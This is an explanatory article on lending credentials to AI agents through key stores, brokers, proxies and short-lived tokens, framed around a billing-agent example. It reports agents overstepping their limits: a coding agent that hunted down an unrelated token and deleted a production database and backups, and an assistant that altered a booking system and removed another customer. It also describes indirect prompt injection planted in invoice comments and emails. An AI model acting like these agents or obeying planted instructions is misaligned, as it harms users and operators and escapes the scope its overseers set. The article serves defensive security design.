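# Lending credentials to AI agents: key stores, per-task checkout and return

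## Why agents are lent keys instead of keeping them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by operating other software, for example to search databases, edit files or send messages. Most of that software requires a login, so the agent needs a password, key or similar credential. Organisations have mostly given agents permanent credentials. They can instead keep the credentials in a central, protected store, lend the agent access for one task, and take it back when the task ends. System administrators borrowed passwords under similar rules well before AI agents existed, and the underlying ideas go back to the operating systems of the 1960s.

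### How an agent uses a tool

A language model on its own only produces text. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe an agent as a model with a memory, an outside environment of files, websites and databases, and tools, which are functions that read or change that environment. To update a file, the model works out the steps, calls a tool to read the file, writes the new content, and calls another tool to save it. Each call is a short piece of text in which the model names a tool and fills in its inputs. An ordinary program outside the model reads that text, sends the matching request to the outside system (the service), and gives the model the reply, and the model then produces the next call.

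A service sees an agent's request and the credential attached to it, but not the task behind the request. A credential is a secret or signed object, such as a password, an API key, a token or a certificate, that the service accepts as proof of permission. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. If the credential is valid and its scope covers the request, the service accepts the request, even when the model has misread its instructions. The service will usually also accept requests from a thief who has copied the credential and is using it from somewhere else.

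Suppose a company has charged a customer for twelve licences instead of ten, and someone in accounts tells the company's billing agent to correct the invoice in the database and post a notice in the billing team's chat channel. The company has given the agent all the logins that a new member of the billing staff would get.

| Service | What the task needs | What a billing employee's credentials might reach |
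|---|---|---|
| Database | Change one invoice record | Every customer's invoices, addresses and payment details, with the right to delete |
| Chat tool | Post in one channel | Every channel open to staff, and private messages to anyone |
| Payment processor | Nothing | Refunds to any customer |
| Email | Nothing | Messages to customers from the company's billing address |

Real billing jobs vary, but the mismatch will be familiar to anyone who has ever looked at what their own work login can open.

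### The permanent key

Programs usually get their credentials from a settings file or an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This practice is older than agents. Koot (2024), in *Introduction to Privileged Access Management*, gives the example of accounting software that looks up a stored password and logs in to a database to register transactions. Koot explains that such passwords tend to go unchanged for a long time because copies sit in configuration files, source code and scheduled tasks, and whoever changes the password has to update all of them.

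The result is standing access, which is permission that stays valid whether or not any current task needs it. The billing agent's database login works even when nobody has asked for a correction. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, traces this to the way employers grant permissions to people. They grant them by job, because working out what a person needs for each task was never practical, and they do the same for agents. A hijacked or misbehaving agent can then use every credential in the bundle, including those its current task doesn't need.

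The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% of whom said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Among the organisations surveyed, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents run under the identities of human users. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata survey finds that enterprises are in time to trust phase* reports that 44% of organisations use or plan to use static API keys for agents. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* found that every organisation in its sample had some persistent credential in its agent systems, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. Firms that sell identity software were involved in all three surveys, so the exact percentages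 deserve some suspicion, but it is hard to doubt that agents commonly have persistent credentials and more access than they need.

In April 2026, a coding agent used a forgotten credential to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. According to Notebookcheck, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation, including deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours.

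According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model: the hosting company kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its interface would wipe both on a single call without asking for confirmation. Still, the token allowed a bad guess in a test environment to cause a live outage. Nobody had given it to the agent for this task. It had been left in a file, still valid, with a scope far wider than its purpose. An organisation that starts lending credentials but leaves tokens like that one in its files gains much less than it thinks.

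The risk of standing access is also hard to notice, because it has no symptoms until something goes wrong, and sometimes none even then. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario similar to the billing example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do, which delays detection.

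A crude check is to list every credential the agent can read and what each one permits, then cross out the permissions that the past month's tasks used. The remaining permissions are the standing exposure. Many organisations would struggle to do even this. A third of the 228 professionals in the Aembit-funded survey did not know how often their organisations replaced their agents' credentials.

### Where the idea comes from

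In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed that each computation on a shared machine should have a list of capabilities. Each capability identifies one object, such as a segment of memory, and the actions permitted on it. A program could use only what was on its list. *Early Capability Architectures* describes the operations in their design, two of which amount to lending. One copies a capability onto a subordinate program's list with specified access rights, and the other deletes it from that list.

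Nine years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which governs how much access to lend: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that it reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. They thought a system with fixed permissions was fairly easy to design, and that most of the complexity came from changing permissions while programs run. For example, if an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, the designer has to decide whether the system should let that person finish or cut them off and ruin their work. The same question comes up constantly in any scheme that lends access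 for one task at a time.

Meanwhile, system administrators also needed a way to lend passwords. Computers and databases come with built-in accounts that have unrestricted access, such as "root" and "Administrator", and several staff members may need the same one. Koot describes a manual solution called the envelope procedure, in which staff keep the password in a sealed paper envelope inside a physical vault. In an emergency someone opens the envelope, which the organisation treats as a security incident, and staff then set a new password and seal it in a new envelope. Koot thinks this is perfectly adequate for a handful of administrators but recommends software once more than about five people need access.

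CU Times' *Privileged password management step by step* (2013) describes a less dramatic version. Someone opens a trouble ticket, mainly to record the need, and an authorised user then asks the keeper of the passwords for the one required. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule like this, which must be followed before access and gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

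Commercial products turned the envelope into checkout and return (vendors often write "check-in"), with two rules: only one person may have the password at a time, and the password changes afterwards. Okta's *Checkout* works this way today, giving one user at a time access for a set period and changing the password when the period ends. The first rule lets the organisation trace actions to a person. The machine's log identifies anyone who logs in as "root" only as root, so the organisation learns who acted only if it knows who had the password at that moment. Ekran System's *Password Checkout* lists being able to tell who acted as a benefit of exclusive use. The second rule is needed because people can remember or copy a password after reading it. Replacing the secret, which is called rotation, makes any remembered or copied version useless.

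### What changes when the borrower is an agent

Conventional software mostly follows steps set by its programmers, so a careful reader of the code can list the permissions it will need. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, depending on the task and what it finds. Human administrators also improvise, but they usually have some sense of what they should leave alone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a case in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, changed the booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list in the process. The user had approved neither action, but its access allowed both. The assistant could not undo the removal.

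Agents may also follow instructions from attackers. In indirect prompt injection, as Kim and colleagues describe it, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker could write in the comment field of a customer's invoice that the last six payments should be refunded as well. A clerk would ignore the comment or show it to a colleague, but the agent might obey it. The refund would succeed if the agent had an employee's full set of logins, but would fail if its credential covered only one invoice record and one channel.

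Agents also work quickly. The PocketOS deletion was over before anyone could have read an alert about it. A one-hour loan, though short for an administrator, is very long for a program that needs the key for only a few seconds.

Having many agents causes a different problem. Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a job, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that systems increasingly create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that persistent credentials become unworkable. The one-borrower rule also becomes hard to follow. If forty copies of the billing agent run at the end of the month, they can queue for a single login, which defeats the purpose of having forty, or share it, in which case nobody can tell which copy changed which invoice. It makes more sense to give each copy a separate credential.

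Koot warns that administrators resent the extra login steps, feel mistrusted, and look for back doors. Agents may look for workarounds too, as the PocketOS agent did when it met an obstacle and found another token.

It is easier to work out in advance what access a task needs when an agent is doing it than when a human administrator is. An administrator's ticket may say that there is a fault on the database server, and nobody can deduce from that which commands the administrator will type. The billing agent's task arrives as text, such as "correct this invoice and post a notice in that channel", and software can work out a set of permissions from it before the agent starts. Noyan argues that this makes agents the first kind of user for whom an organisation can enforce access task by task.

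Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can add text to the task description can enlarge the grant. Noyan also differs from older capability systems, which trusted a program to hold its own capabilities and to narrow them when passing them on. Strangers can manipulate a language model, so it does not merit the same trust, and separate software outside the agent's control has to decide what the agent can access.

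Official statements of least privilege have moved the same way. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on AI safety research priorities, Bengio and colleagues define it for agents as the minimum access needed for the current task and context, with the scope changing as the task changes. They advise developers to attach permissions to the task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and to require explicit authorisation for any wider access. The principle has hardly changed, since Saltzer and Schroeder's wording already included "the job", but somebody is now expected to recalculate the permissions for every job. The report calls this one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, but notes that it is not yet enforceable regulation.

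### One loan from start to finish

Two pieces of software do most of the work. The key store, or vault, holds the long-lived credentials. The broker stands between the agent and the key store, receives requests, applies the organisation's policy and arranges access. For the billing agent, one loan goes like this:

1. **Request.** The agent, or the program running it, tells the broker what the task is and asks for access to the invoice and the channel.
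2. **Decision.** The broker checks the request against policy, and where the stakes are high it asks a person.
3. **Issue.** The broker arranges access with that scope and opens a lease, its record of who has the access, what it covers and when it ends. The time to live, how long the access stays valid, might be ten minutes.
4. **Use.** The agent corrects the invoice and posts the notice.
5. **Return.** The agent reports that it has finished, or the ten minutes run out. Either way the broker ends the access, and it rotates any long-lived secret that the agent has seen.
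6. **Record.** The broker and the two services keep entries that connect the request, the decision and each action to this agent and to the person in accounts who set the task.

The record comes last on the list, but logging has to start at the first step, because a refused request never reaches the return step and may be the one an investigator most wants to see. An agent with a permanent key performs only the fourth step.

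## Choosing what the agent receives: a proxied call, a temporary token or the key itself

After approving the billing agent's request, the broker can keep the credential and call the service on the agent's behalf, obtain a temporary token for the agent, or give it the real key and cancel that key when the task ends. The choice determines what a thief would find in the agent's memory, and broker designers disagree about which option to use.

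### A broker in two halves

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out all three options in a single design. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols. Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute posted it as an individual on 29 March 2026. No IETF working group took it up, it expired on 30 September 2026, and no second version seems to have followed. The nearest live draft is *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026). Sweeney describes CB4A as the existing work closest to this protocol in architecture, and adds rules for user consent and for passing access from one agent to another. CB4A is not a standard and may never become one, but Hartman is unusually frank about the weaknesses of each option, including the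 recommended one.

CB4A splits the broker into two programs. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request and has no access to secrets. The credential delivery point handles the secrets and has no say in policy. With a minted token, a request goes like this:

1. The agent signs a form that names the service, the action, the resource, the scope and a time to live. Hartman's example is a message to one Slack channel, with a time to live of 60 seconds.
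2. The decision point checks the agent's identity and compares the request with policy and with the agent's past behaviour. It can narrow the scope, and it sends riskier requests to a person.
3. If the answer is yes, the decision point signs an approval and sends it to the delivery point.
4. The delivery point, which accepts only signed approvals, takes the long-lived credential from the key store, uses it to create a short-lived token, and wipes the long-lived credential from its own memory.
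5. The agent uses the token until it expires, and has to prove its identity again to get another.

The form has a space for the agent's reasons, but the decision point must ignore them. A hijacked agent could write a persuasive reason, so Hartman keeps that text only for investigators.

An attacker who takes over the agent gets its identity, which lasts an hour by default, and can submit requests but not approve them. An attacker who takes over the decision point can approve any request but can't read the secrets, though this is still dangerous if they also control an agent that can collect the tokens. Taking over the delivery point is much worse, because the attacker can copy the real credentials that pass through it and use them without further approval. Hartman rates this as the only critical threat in the design and concedes that minting a credential always exposes it briefly. Separating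 decisions from delivery therefore protects the secrets from flaws in the policy software, which has to read whatever agents send it, but does little against flaws in the delivery software.

### The broker makes the call

In Hartman's proxy model, the agent sends its request and a session token to the broker instead of the service. The broker checks the token, adds the real credential, forwards the request and passes back the reply. When the billing agent posts its notice this way, its memory contains the message, the session token and the chat tool's reply, but nothing that the chat tool would accept as a login.

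*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a proxy for healthcare agents, a small program that runs beside each agent and holds its keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and other services. An audit had found keys scattered through start-up scripts, settings files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but does not get the keys. The proxy limits how often the agent can call, which destinations it can reach and how much it can send. The attacker can still do damage within those limits while they control the agent.

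With a proxy, every call makes two network trips. Hartman gives no figures for the delay, but *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports that a simple policy-checking proxy added about 8 milliseconds at the median. A language model usually takes far longer to produce its next call. The more serious problems come with scale, because heavy traffic can overwhelm the proxy, and if it fails, every agent behind it stops.

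The proxy works with almost any service, because the service receives what looks like an ordinary authenticated request, but someone has to configure the proxy for each service's format. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, report a formatting mistake in a test of their own company's proxy. The proxy put the key for an economic data service in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address and replied that the key was missing. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't do its job, and a failure like this can tempt a hurried developer to paste the key into the prompt.

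Some client software won't run unless it finds a key in its settings. The operator can give it a dummy string and have the proxy replace that string with the real key in outgoing requests, which is called placeholder substitution. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* explains how the company's open-source proxy does this. The agent sends a request with the dummy string where the key would go. The proxy can decrypt the request because the operator has installed the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. The proxy checks that the destination is on its list of permitted hosts, swaps in the real credential for that host, encrypts the request again and sends it on. If the agent bypasses the proxy, the service receives the dummy string and rejects it.

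Infisical's demonstration also shows, apparently by accident, how the technique can fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent the dummy string to Postman Echo, a test site that returns whatever it receives. The operator had put the site on the permitted list, so the proxy replaced the dummy string with the stored credential, and the site returned the real value. The reply proved that the swap works, as Infisical intended, but it also gave the agent the secret. Any permitted service that repeats request headers in an error message could expose a credential in the same way. Operators should keep such services off the list, and it would be sensible for the proxy to search each reply for the credential it has just inserted.

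In that demonstration the agent and the proxy also ran on the same machine, a setup that Infisical admits provides no isolation. The technique covers only HTTP, the protocol used by websites and most online services, so it doesn't work for the many databases that use their own protocols.

### The broker mints a temporary token

Here the broker uses the long-lived credential once, to obtain a short-lived token with a narrower scope. It gives the token to the agent, which calls the service directly. Hartman recommends this model wherever the service supports it. The large cloud providers and GitHub support it, each in its own way. Several use OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to an account.

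| Platform | How the broker gets the token | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Asks the Security Token Service to let it assume a role | Temporary access keys, which a session policy can narrow |
| Google Cloud | Impersonates a service account and requests an access token | A short-lived OAuth token |
| Microsoft Azure | Sends its client credentials to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service | A short-lived OAuth token |
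| GitHub | Requests an installation token for a GitHub App | A short-lived token for particular repositories |

OAuth also has a general procedure, token exchange, for swapping a long-lived token for one that expires sooner and grants less access, but the service has to support it.

Creating a temporary token causes a delay at the start. In He and Yu's measurements, this took a median of 47 milliseconds at AWS and 12 on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent then calls the service directly at full speed.

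An agent that receives a temporary token has a working credential in its memory. Unless the service also requires proof that the sender holds a matching private key, a stolen copy will work until the token expires. The service limits how short the token's lifetime can be. Hartman has in mind lifetimes of seconds to minutes, but the shortest that AWS allows is 15 minutes, so a token issued for a twenty-second task stays usable for more than fourteen minutes after the task ends. The service also limits how far the broker can narrow the token's scope. AWS, for example, can restrict a token to changing one firewall, but can't always restrict which port the agent opens.

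### The agent gets the real key

Some older services offer only long-lived keys. For these, Hartman's last resort is to give the agent the actual key and immediately schedule its revocation for the end of the task. This adds no delay to the agent's calls and works with any service that lets the broker cancel a key. However, it seems at odds with the design's opening summary, where Hartman promises that agents never hold long-lived credentials. Hartman advises against it for anything new and has the broker flag each use in its audit log.

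While the task runs, the agent's memory contains a key with its full permissions. Kenney and colleagues note that copies can also end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Cancelling the key makes all those copies useless at once. But if the cancellation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely, and nothing in the agent's work will reveal the problem. The broker should therefore try the old key after every return and raise an alarm if the service still accepts it.

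The key also has to be used only for this task. If the payroll software uses the same key, revoking it will stop payroll, and someone will soon disable revocation.

### One certified action

A proxy forwards any number of requests that its policy allows. The Sovereign Execution Broker, which He and Yu built for changes to cloud infrastructure, is stricter because it carries out only a single action that a separate system has already approved in detail.

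Applied to the billing task, it would work like this. The agent proposes to change the licence count on one invoice from twelve to ten. An admission system examines the proposal and, if it passes, signs a certificate that contains the operation, the invoice, the exact values, a validity period and a single-use number. The broker then checks that:

- the signature is genuine and the request matches the certificate
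- the certificate is in date, and nobody has revoked it or changed the policy since
- the single-use number is new
- the invoice has not changed since the approval
- the service, or the broker itself, can enforce every limit in the certificate.

If a colleague has already corrected the invoice, the broker refuses. If every check passes, the broker creates a short-lived credential for its own use, makes the change and records the outcome. The agent never receives a credential that it could use for a second change. After a crash, the certificate can't be used again unless the broker can prove that the first attempt changed nothing.

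The broker's checks added a median of 28 milliseconds to Kubernetes changes and 137 milliseconds to AWS firewall changes. Looking up the firewall's current state took more than half of the AWS time. AWS's limits on token requests also held the broker to about 240 changes a second. With the strictest setting, which rejects a certificate if anything about the target has changed, the broker turned away 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. These delays and limits are trivial for correcting an invoice but would be a nuisance for a program that makes thousands of small changes a second.

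He and Yu also ran 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of simulated attack and fault, and the broker blocked every improper change. They designed both the checks and the tests, so this mainly shows that the prototype does what they intended. The guarantee also depends on the services rejecting changes from any agent that bypasses the broker. The broker doesn't check whether an approved action is a good idea, so if the admission system certifies a correction to the wrong invoice, the broker will make it.

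### Should an agent ever hold a working credential?

*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) calls Hartman's preference for minted tokens "backward" for most enterprises today and argues that the proxy should come first.

Hartman's case is largely about operations. With a proxy, every request from every agent depends on one program. With minting, the broker is needed only to issue the token, and an agent that already has its token can finish the task even if the broker goes down. Cloud providers have issued tokens like this at very large scale for years. A proxy also handles the content of every request and reply. Hartman counts this as an advantage, since the broker can inspect and filter the traffic, but an intruder in the proxy could read customers' invoices as well as the company's keys. A minted token has a narrow scope and a short life, which limits the damage if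 it leaks, and tying it to a private key can make it useless to a thief.

Posta replies that the last protection is mostly unavailable. Both the issuer and the service have to support it, and ordinary API keys, GitHub's personal access tokens and most tokens for online business software don't. Without that protection, a short lifetime reduces the danger from a stolen token but doesn't remove it. Even without an attacker, an agent might pass its key to another program to get the job done. Many services also can't issue a suitable token on request. For GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, Posta says, a user has to approve access in a browser, and something then has to store the resulting token.

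Hartman lists GitHub among the services that can mint tokens and Posta lists it among those that can't, because they mean different tokens. GitHub can mint a token that lets an agent act as an installed app, but it has no equivalent for an agent that must act as a particular employee.

Posta's view is popular among companies that sell brokers. Kong released Token Vault on 9 November, and *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Kong executive Reza Shafii on the need to extend agents' access "without expanding the credentials those agents hold". Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as users of similar designs. Sweeney also favours this approach, giving the agent a token that works only at a delegation server, which makes the call and returns only the reply. Posta's employer sells a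 proxy too, but Posta acknowledges the main drawback, that the proxy's database ends up holding every user's tokens and becomes an obvious target. Minting temporary tokens doesn't avoid that problem, because Hartman's key store also holds long-lived credentials.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model from the program that runs it. The program must have credentials, preferably short-lived ones, but the model "MUST NOT have access" to them. This position has a better chance than CB4A of becoming a standard, because the draft comes from employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a document of its own. The draft would allow a minted token, provided the token stays in the program and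 out of the text that the model reads, so that planted instructions can't make the model reveal it.

Whether that separation holds depends on the agent's tools. If the billing agent can only call "correct this invoice" and "post this notice", the model can't look inside the program that carries out those calls. A coding agent that can run any command can print its environment variables or open a settings file, and the PocketOS agent found its token in much the same way. For such an agent, Posta is right that the credential should be kept somewhere else. For an agent with a few fixed tools, a minted token is only slightly less safe than a proxy and avoids a central bottleneck. When a service can't mint tokens, Hartman also falls back on a proxy, so the two sides barely disagree.

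Neither arrangement stops a hijacked agent from misusing the access it has. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without their proxy, on a scale up to 25. With the proxy, the risk from secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from over-broad permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the judgement of people who sell the proxy, but the smaller drop for permissions makes sense. The proxy will attach a credential to a request to delete everything if the credential allows deletion and the proxy's policy doesn't forbid it.

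### What the billing agent should get

For the database, a temporary login is the better choice, and the tool server should hold it. *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, by Lynch and Panchal, describes how to do this with Vault, a widely used key store. The agent's program exchanges the accounts employee's login token for one that identifies both the employee and the agent. A separate tool server presents the new token to Vault, which creates a temporary database username and password. The tool server then makes the correction and returns the result, so the password never reaches the model. An HTTP proxy would not work here if the database uses its own protocol.

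With this approach, the correction can't go ahead if Vault is down, and each new login means another database connection. Vault can instead rotate one shared login at intervals, but then it is harder to tell which session did what. In Lynch and Panchal's design, Vault sets permissions according to the person's group, so the temporary login might reach every invoice that the accounts staff can. The tool server has to limit the agent to the invoice it needs.

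The agent should get a proxied call for the chat tool. The proxy keeps the long-lived chat token and accepts only posts to the billing team's channel. The extra network trip won't noticeably delay a single short message. The agent should get no access to the payment processor or email.

Other agents and services call for different choices:

| Situation | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|
| The service mints narrow, short-lived tokens, and the agent has only fixed tools | A minted token, which the tool program holds |
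| The agent can run its own code | A proxied call, with the proxy on another machine |
| The service offers only long-lived keys or tokens that a user approves in a browser | A proxied call |
| The task is one high-stakes change whose details are known in advance | The result of a certified action |
| The service offers only long-lived keys, and no proxy can handle its traffic | The real key, for this task only, with a check that revocation worked |

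### Checking for leftover secrets

The operator should test the finished system, because even an arrangement that looks sound on a diagram can leave a key in an old log file. The tests by Kenney and colleagues are a useful starting point. On 27 September 2026 they ran 16 probes from inside their proxy's sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. They searched environment variables, the usual credential files and outgoing request headers, and they called echo sites and unrelated services to see whether the proxy would send a credential to the wrong place. They also confirmed that a real GitHub request succeeded, since a sandbox with no network connection would pass all the other tests. Every probe gave the result they wanted. However, the test was small, was run by the product's own makers, and looked for secrets by their typical patterns, which can miss unfamiliar formats.

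The billing agent's operator can search more reliably, because the operator can choose the secrets to look for:

1. Put test credentials with very limited permissions in the key store, one for the chat tool and one for the account that creates database logins.
2. Run the billing task on a test invoice and a test channel, and confirm that the invoice changes and the notice appears.
3. While the agent is running, search its memory, environment variables and files for the exact test values. From inside its environment, also try the internal address where cloud machines collect credentials. The attempt should fail.
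4. Have the agent call an echo site and an unrelated service through the same connection. Neither reply should contain a test value.
5. Afterwards, search the transcripts, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages for the test values, including encoded forms such as Base64.
6. Paste one test value into a spare transcript and search again, to make sure that the search can find it.

If a test value turns up anywhere else, the real credential would have leaked by the same route. The operator should close that route, rotate the real credential and run the test again. The search may also turn up the temporary database login, which is a smaller problem, but the operator should try the login after the lease ends to confirm that the database refuses it.

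## Deciding how much access a task needs and who approves it

The billing agent needs to change one invoice and post in one channel. Before the broker can lend that access, someone has to translate those needs into limits that a database and a chat tool can enforce. A hijacked agent can do damage if the limits are too loose, but limits that are too tight stop the job halfway and send a stream of requests to whoever approves exceptions.

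### Four places to narrow access

An organisation can restrict which tools it gives the model, which calls the model can make with them, which arguments (inputs) those calls can include, and how much data they return.

| Where the limit applies | Limit for the billing agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model sees the database and chat tools, but not email or payments | It deletes invoices or messages the whole company |
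| Permitted calls | It can read and update invoices and post messages, but not delete anything | It changes the wrong invoice or posts in the wrong channel |
| Arguments | It can change only the licence count on this invoice and post only in the billing channel | It enters the wrong number or posts a customer's details |
| Returned data | It gets the licence count, price and total, but no address, payment details or customer comments | It enters the wrong number |

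Hiding tools is the easiest of these. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) replayed recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a test environment for prompt injection. With a list of permitted tools as the only defence, an estimated 9.6% of attacks still got a harmful step through. A full audit of the calls cut this to 2.0%. About 60% of ordinary tasks went through with the list alone. The replay counted every blocked task as a failure, but a live agent might have found another way to finish.

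Hiding a tool also doesn't change what the credential allows. An agent that can run its own code can call the service without the tool, so the credential or the tool server has to enforce the same limit.

Arguments are harder to restrict because most services can't express limits on them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money but can't restrict it to transferring $100 to Bob. Finer scopes don't fix this, since nobody can define one for every amount and recipient, and sometimes the right value is unknown until another service supplies it.

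A tool server can avoid the problem by removing the argument. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tests this with hotel software, where the tool server holds the only database credentials and the tool has no input for choosing a hotel. An agent that follows a planted instruction to fetch another hotel's figures therefore has no way to specify that hotel. The billing company's tool server could likewise fix the invoice number when the task starts, so that the agent supplies only the new licence count.

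Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a more ambitious solution for values that depend on several services. Suppose the task is to set the licence count to the number in the customer's contract. Each service receives the task and uses a language model to translate it into the exact call it should expect. The contract system signs the value it returns, with a record of its source. If that value is 10, the invoice database accepts a change to 10, but a change to 11 triggers a question to the user.

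PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls in AuthBench, a benchmark its designers built for it. (*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an unrelated benchmark, also called AuthBench, that tests whether agents can work out permission boundaries before they act.) PAuth's design assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has read it carefully, and that every service can run a language model. Few billing databases can run one. When the exact change is known in advance, as when reducing twelve licences to ten, a fixed limit in the tool server is enough and much simpler.

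Limits on returned data matter because the broker can't take information back when the lease ends. The customer's address, for example, stays in the model's conversation. Leaving out the comment field also prevents an attacker from using it to reach the agent.

A task sometimes has no single smallest grant. Suppose the accounts software offers one permission for editing invoices, which also covers customer addresses, and another for issuing credit notes, which also covers refunds. Either would fix the overcharge, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such ties in about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks on Google's. Ranking permissions by risk level often fails to break the tie, so somebody who knows the business has to choose. Microsoft's scale, for example, puts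 a grant that reaches 355 operations on the same level as one that reaches 11.

### Can software work out the limits?

Noyan built and tested a system that sets permissions from the text of the task. It grants a permission only if three checks agree:

- **Role ceiling:** the permission is on the list for the department that set the task.
- **Task classifier:** a small language model reads the task description and predicts that the task needs it.
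- **Prohibited combinations:** it doesn't form a dangerous pair with another permission, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless the department's work requires both.

The dataset had 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the minimum permissions the task needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. The classifier has 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor.

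To compare results, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all of them has a total weight of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The score is the share of this weight that the system removes.

Suppose the billing task needs to read the database, write to it and post in chat. Reading is a top-tier permission in Noyan's scheme. If writing is also top-tier and posting is middle-tier, the task needs a weight of 8.

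| What the broker grants | Weight granted | Weight removed | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0 | Yes |
| Read, write and post | 8 | 23 (74%) | Yes |
| Those three and an unneeded top-tier permission | 11 | 20 (65%) | Yes |
| Read and write only | 6 | 25 (81%) | No |

If a grant's score improves with every permission removed, including those the task needs, the best score goes to a grant too narrow for the task to succeed. The score therefore means little without the rate at which needed access is wrongly denied.

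On the test tasks, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier alone denied 21% of tasks something they needed, and the combination denied 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a 10% limit on such denials for a system that blocks real work, as well as a minimum precision. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model Noyan tried as an alternative classifier, wrongly denied 11% of tasks but gave 42% of them something extra, nearly twice the small model's rate.

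Noyan blames the coarse permissions more than the classifier. A quarter of the excess grants were for database reading, a single permission that covers both looking up a price and copying the customer table. Splitting that permission by data sensitivity should reduce these grants, but it would do less for wrongful denials, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

The rules against combining certain permissions added nothing while the classifier was working. With the classifier switched off, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data analysts lost the most. Every department may read uploaded files, so the rule against combining uploads with web requests removed web access from analysts' tasks that involved no upload. Noyan suggests applying these rules only when an agent tries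 to use both permissions. That would have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested it on a running agent.

All 600 descriptions were written honestly, so these results don't show what happens when an attacker adds text to one. The classifier predicts which permissions the text requires, but it can't identify who wrote each sentence. For example, the accounts employee might paste a customer's email into the billing task, and the email might end with a request to send the full customer list to an outside auditor. A perfectly accurate classifier would then grant permission to read the database and send external email, because the text requires both.

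The other two checks might not help, because Finance in Noyan's invented company is allowed that combination, since its staff write to auditors. A more accurate classifier would make no difference. The broker should build the description from fields that only authorised staff can fill in, and exclude emails, tickets and documents.

For routine work, the broker can look up the access a task needs instead of guessing. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewed list specifies the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't write or extend it. An accounts department that corrects invoices every day could, in an afternoon, write a list that allows the agent to update the licence count on the named invoice and post in the billing channel. A classifier makes more sense for unforeseen tasks, and a person should handle its mistakes.

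### Why not let the agent choose?

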